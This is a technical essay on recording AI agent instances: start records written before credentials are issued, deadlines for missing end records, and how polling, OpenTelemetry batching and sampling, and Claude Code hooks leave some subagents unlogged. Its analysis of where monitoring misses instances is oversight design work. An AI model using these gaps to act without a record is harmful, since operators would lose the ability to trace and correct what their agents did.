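### Storing the record before the instance can act

The order of steps decides whether an instance can act without leaving a record.

1. The orchestrator writes the start record and waits until the log confirms that it has stored it.
2. It gives the instance its credentials and its task.
3. The instance works.
4. The orchestrator withdraws the credentials and writes an end record with the time and the outcome.

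If the orchestrator records an instance before starting it, a crash between the two steps leaves a log entry for an instance that never ran. This is a small error that a later check can correct. If the orchestrator starts the instance first and crashes before recording it, the instance could change a file and leave nothing in the log. The kernel follows the safer order by sending a fork notice before letting the child run.

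If the log takes 10 milliseconds to store a record, waiting for it delays an 8-second instance by only about 0.1% of its lifetime. Sending the record to a buffer and continuing without waiting would be faster, but the record would then be subject to the same risks as any other buffered event.

A faulty orchestrator, or a program that bypasses it, could still skip the first step. One safeguard is to have the credential service issue credentials only to instances with a stored start record. An unrecorded instance could still exchange messages with the model, but it couldn't use anything that requires those credentials. The safeguard fails if the instance can obtain credentials from another program on the machine.

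### Closing instances that leave no end record

The fourth step never happens if the orchestrator crashes or the machine loses power. Without a further rule, the log would then show the instance as running forever.

The usual remedy for a missing end record is a time limit. The orchestrator includes a deadline in the start record, and if the deadline passes with no end record, a separate checker adds one marked "timed out". The mark is important because the deadline is only the latest time the instance could have ended. The checker also has to stop the instance or withdraw its credentials at the deadline. Otherwise the log could show an instance as finished while it was still changing files.

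Time limits are already common in software that manages agents. An example in Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, the guide to running OpenAI-based agents on Temporal's orchestration software, limits each model call to 30 seconds. An instance may make many calls, so it also needs its own deadline.

A shorter deadline closes missing records sooner but stops more instances that are still working. If lifetimes are exponential with a mean of 8 seconds, a 30-second limit would stop about 2.4% of instances, and a 60-second limit would stop about 0.06%.

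### Ten thousand instances in an hour

Suppose an orchestrator starts 10,000 instances evenly over an hour, with exponentially distributed lifetimes averaging 8 seconds. Every 60 seconds, a monitoring program fetches the registry, which is the orchestrator's list of active instances.

The orchestrator starts about 2.8 instances a second, so by Little's law about 22 are alive at a time. The capture formula gives

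p = (8/60)(1 − e^(−60/8)) ≈ 0.133

so the monitoring program lists about 1,330 of the 10,000 instances and never lists the other 8,670.

As with processes, the listings over-represent long-lived instances. The listed instances live for about 16 seconds on average, twice the true mean, and account for about 27% of all instances' total running time.

The next table compares polling at several intervals with start and end records. An entry is one line about one instance.

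| Method | Entries in the hour | Instances recorded |
|---|---|---|
| List every 60 s | 1,330 | 13% |
| List every 4 s | 20,000 | 79% |
| List every 0.16 s | 500,000 | 99% |
| Start and end records | 20,000 | All, if the log stores every record |

If polling stored only as many entries as a full set of start and end records, it would miss about 2,100 instances. To miss only 100, it would need 25 times as many entries. A polling program can save space by storing only the changes since the last listing, but it still has to request 22,500 listings an hour. The start and end records amount to fewer than six a second, which almost any database can store.

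Polling would still be useful as a check on the end records. If 1% of them went missing and there were no deadline, 100 finished instances would still appear to be running by the end of the hour, more than four times the number actually running. With a 60-second deadline, the table of active instances would have only one or two false entries at a time.

### Spans that end too late

Many developers already collect events from their agents and may assume that those events cover every instance. The usual format is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. Its basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with a start time and an end time. A trace is a set of related spans, such as those for a user's request and all the operations that followed from it.

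A span seems to contain both the start and end records of an instance. But under OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification, the built-in components pass on only finished spans, so the start record doesn't leave the program until the span ends. One component sends each span as soon as it finishes. The other collects finished spans into batches, with these default settings.

| Setting | Default |
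|---|---|
| Delay between batches | 5 seconds |
| Largest batch | 512 spans |
| Queue | 2,048 spans |
| Time limit for sending a batch | 30 seconds |

Suppose each of the 10,000 instances has its own process, with one outer span for its whole life and smaller spans for its model requests and tool calls. If the orchestrator kills the process, the outer span never finishes, so the process never sends it. The smaller spans survive only if they finished before the last batch was sent. With a mean life of 8 seconds, 46% of instances live for less than the 5-second batch delay, so at least that share would leave no spans if the orchestrator killed every instance. Reducing the delay to one second would lower this minimum to about 12%.

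If all the instances run inside one program instead, a crash loses the outer spans of the about 22 instances still running, along with any spans that finished since the last batch. On average, seven instances would have finished since then.

Claude Code uses the same 5-second interval for traces and log events, and sends metrics, such as the number of sessions, every 60 seconds. When it exits normally, it tries to send any remaining data, but Anthropic warns that this attempt has a short time limit and can fail if the receiving server is slow. If something kills the process first, the unsent data is lost. Anthropic recommends shorter intervals for brief tasks, and its documentation includes an example that shortens all three.

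Errors can also go unnoticed. If Claude Code can't reach the receiving server, it drops the data and by default carries on without reporting the failure to the application that started it. A developer can turn on error messages, but the agent still doesn't wait. That is sensible for performance data, because a monitoring fault shouldn't stop the work, but an agent shouldn't begin work until its start record has been received.

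A large number of agents can also overflow the queue. Suppose one program runs 10,000 instances, each finishing one span a second, and sending a batch of 512 takes 100 milliseconds. The built-in component sends one batch at a time, so it can send at most 5,120 spans a second. The queue fills in 0.4 seconds, and the program then loses 49% of its spans.

Sequence numbers help less here than they did for process events. Claude Code numbers its log events from zero in each process, but when a process is killed, the missing events are its last ones, so there is no later number to reveal the gap.

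OpenTelemetry lets a developer add a component that the program calls when a span starts, and that component can send a record immediately. OpenAI's Agents SDK also calls such components at the start and end of each span. But OpenTelemetry specifies that the code called at the start should not block, and OpenAI advises that it should not block for long, so neither is a good place to wait for a log to confirm that it has stored the record. The orchestrator should write the start record itself, and spans can record what happens next.

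### Why sampling suits performance work

Storing every span from a busy service is expensive, so operators often keep only a sample. OpenTelemetry describes sampling as a way to reduce noise and overhead.

A small sample is usually enough to measure performance. Keeping 1% of the 10,000 instances leaves about 100, and their average life would typically be within 0.8 seconds of the true average of 8 seconds. That is accurate enough for an operator who wants to know whether instances have become slower.

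An investigator who wants to know which instance changed `settings.conf` has a 1% chance of finding it in the sample, compared with a 13% chance from listing the instances once a minute. A larger service doesn't raise this 1% chance, though it makes the performance estimate more precise.

Sampling often omits related instances together. OpenTelemetry usually makes one sampling decision per trace, based on the trace's random identifier, and applies it to every span in the trace. If an agent starts 20 subagents under one trace, the sample contains all 21 agents or none. This keeps each recorded trace whole, but when a subagent is missing, its parent's record is missing too and can't be used to fill the gap.

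The program also usually decides which traces to keep before the instance has done anything, so it can't favour the instances that cause harm. A receiving server can instead wait for a trace to arrive and keep those with errors or unusual delays. That would help with a failed task, but the helper's change succeeded in 40 milliseconds and would look normal.

Operators can sample traces and still keep a start record for every instance. OpenTelemetry can be set to record a span and pass it to local components without exporting it. One of these components could write a short entry for every instance, while the exporter sends full details for only 1%. OpenTelemetry keeps every trace by default, so sampling causes gaps only where somebody has turned it on.

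### What Claude Code records about its subagents

Hugging Face's *Context Course documentation* compares four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi) and describes Claude Code as having the richest set of events to which users can attach code. Claude Code calls this code a hook. One of these events, SubagentStart, is close to a start record.

Claude Code's SubagentStart hook runs when Claude starts a subagent, and it receives the subagent's identifier and type. By default, Claude Code waits for a hook to finish, so the hook can store a record before the subagent begins. But Anthropic says the hook can't prevent the subagent from starting. If the log is unavailable, the hook fails and the subagent starts anyway.

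An administrator can enforce the rule when a subagent tries to use a tool. Another hook event, PreToolUse, runs before each tool call, including those a subagent makes. Its hook receives the subagent's identifier and can refuse the call. If the hook refuses every call from a subagent that has no stored start record, an unrecorded subagent can't use its tools. It could still send messages to the model, but it couldn't run `./update.sh`.

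SubagentStart also doesn't supply the task. A PreToolUse hook can save the task from the parent's call to the tool that starts subagents, but the subagent doesn't exist yet at that point, so it has no identifier. The administrator has to join this record to the SubagentStart record afterwards.

Starts and stops don't pair one to one. SubagentStart runs again when Claude resumes a subagent, and each time an in-process teammate handles a new message. SubagentStop also runs when Claude Code's internal agents finish, such as those it uses to suggest prompts. If Claude started three subagents and resumed one of them, and Claude Code ran two internal agents, the hooks would record four starts and six stops. Counting the distinct identifiers in the start records gives the correct total of three subagents.

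A hook can also run in the background, so that Claude Code doesn't wait for it. But when a session without a user present closes, Claude Code kills any background hook that is still running, so a session lasting a few seconds could end before its start record reaches the log. Hooks that run at the end of a session have 1.5 seconds by default, which may be too little time to send an end record to a slow server, though an administrator can extend the limit.

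A hook that is an ordinary shell command runs as its own process. A process recorder on the machine therefore saves the kernel's creation event for each such SubagentStart hook, even if the hook fails to write to its own log. If an administrator passed the subagent's type as an argument to the hook, the process log would also hold a basic record of the subagent's start.

Claude Code's exported events are a separate source, which an administrator has to turn on. Anthropic's published list includes an event for a completed subagent, with its type, running time and number of tool calls, but no event for a subagent starting. The table shows what records a subagent would leave if something killed the whole program 3 seconds after the subagent started, during its first model request.

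| Record | When Claude Code produces it | After the kill |
|---|---|---|
| SubagentStart hook | When the subagent starts | Present, if the hook had stored it |
| Permission decision for the call that starts the subagent | Before the call runs | Present only if a batch went out in those 3 seconds |
| Model request event | After the request finishes | Missing |
| Subagent completed event | When the subagent returns its result | Missing |
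| Span for the subagent's work | When the work finishes | Missing |

The permission decision is the exported event that most resembles a start record. When detailed logging is on, it includes the subagent's type but not its identifier.

Recent versions provide good evidence of ancestry for subagents that live long enough to finish some work. Each model or tool event from such a subagent includes its own identifier and that of the agent that started or last resumed it, so an investigator can rebuild the tree of agents from whatever events arrive. Events from in-process teammates don't include these identifiers.

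Claude Code also saves each subagent's conversation in a separate file on the machine and, by default, deletes these files after 30 days. They may help when the exported events are incomplete, if the machine still exists and the investigator gets to the files before they are deleted.

OpenAI's platform has tracing on by default, but it builds each trace only after a turn (one cycle of work on a user's message) ends. In the example session, the trace of the 21-second subagent would not have been ready until the 97-second turn was over. A separate stream of events reports progress while the agent works. A customer who downloads traces receives only those that are ready at that moment and has to ask again for later ones, which is a form of polling. A customer who asks late can still get any trace that OpenAI has kept, because a trace, unlike a process, remains after the work ends.

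### The size of real swarms

The example of 10,000 instances in an hour is small compared with the largest published run. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of on the order of 10,000 agents, working at the same time, that solved the problem about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages between September 1 and 5 and about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of model output. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours.

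OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of instances that started or their lifetimes. With 10,000 alive at a time for 88 hours, the possible totals cover an enormous range.

| Mean life | Starts per second | Starts in 88 hours | Share listed by polling every 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1,250 | 396 million | 13% |
| 18 seconds | 556 | 176 million | 29% |
| 1 hour | 2.8 | 880,000 | 99% |
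| 88 hours | None after the first 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

If every instance sent at least one message, the message count limits the number of instances to 2.7 million, which puts their mean life at about 20 minutes or more. The bound is rough because some instances may have sent nothing, and because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run, so there may have been fewer than 10,000 agents at first. Still, the figures fit a swarm of fairly long-lived agents better than instances that each lived 8 seconds. A registry polled once a minute might well have listed nearly all the instances, though it would have missed most of the commands they ran.

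Published lifetimes come from much smaller tests. The subagent calls that Zheng and colleagues timed in Claude Code averaged about 18 seconds, and the two subagents in OpenAI's example ran for 24 and 21 seconds. These tests show that some instances last less than a minute, but the samples are too small to show how common that is. The 8-second mean in the worked example is an assumption.

Storing start and end records would be practical in any of these cases. Even at 1,250 starts a second, the orchestrator would produce 2,500 records a second, and the collector in the earlier example can handle 12,000. Two 1 KB records for each of 2.7 million instances would take 5.4 GB. The text that the agents produced would take roughly 520 GB at about four bytes per token, so an operator who keeps the text would need only about 1% more storage for the records.

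### Registries and legal duties to log

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the system available to anyone who deals with the instance, including people outside the organisation that runs it. A company that received a suspicious request from an agent could use the identifier to find out what kind of system sent it and whom to contact.

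A registry built on this idea could list deployed agents or individual instances. An entry for a deployed agent, such as "invoice assistant, run by the finance department", rarely changes, so a monthly survey could keep it accurate. All 10,000 instances in the example might belong to that one entry. A registry of instances needs to record each one as it starts, because a survey would find only the 22 or so running at the time. It also has to keep each record after the instance ends, or the company that looks up an identifier a minute later will probably find nothing.

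Legal logging requirements cover what a system did. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help identify situations where the system may present a risk and support monitoring after the system is on the market. Other articles require the companies that supply and use such systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. By default, Claude Code deletes local conversation files after 30 days, which would be too soon for a log covered by this requirement.

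The EU AI Act doesn't require a record for each agent instance. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end of each use. The logging requirement applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by purpose, such as screening job applicants. A swarm of agents working on mathematics wouldn't normally be covered, however many instances it started.

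The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date of application for most high-risk systems, but that date has been in dispute. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies can find the date that binds them in the current text of the Act.

| Record | Question it answers | Entries for the example hour |
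|---|---|---|
| Registry of deployed agents | Who is responsible for this agent? | 1 |
| List of active instances | Which instances are running now? | About 22 |
| Start and end records | Which instances existed, on whose behalf and with what access? | 20,000 |
| Logs under Article 12 | What did a high-risk system do that could create a risk? | Depends on the system |
| Process events | Which commands ran, and which process started each one? | Depends on the commands |

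A company could meet one of these needs but not another. For example, it could register its invoice assistant and log every invoice the assistant approves, but still be unable to tell which of 10,000 instances ran the helper at 12:00:20. To identify the instance, it needs the instance's start record, the helper's creation event, and an entry that connects the two.
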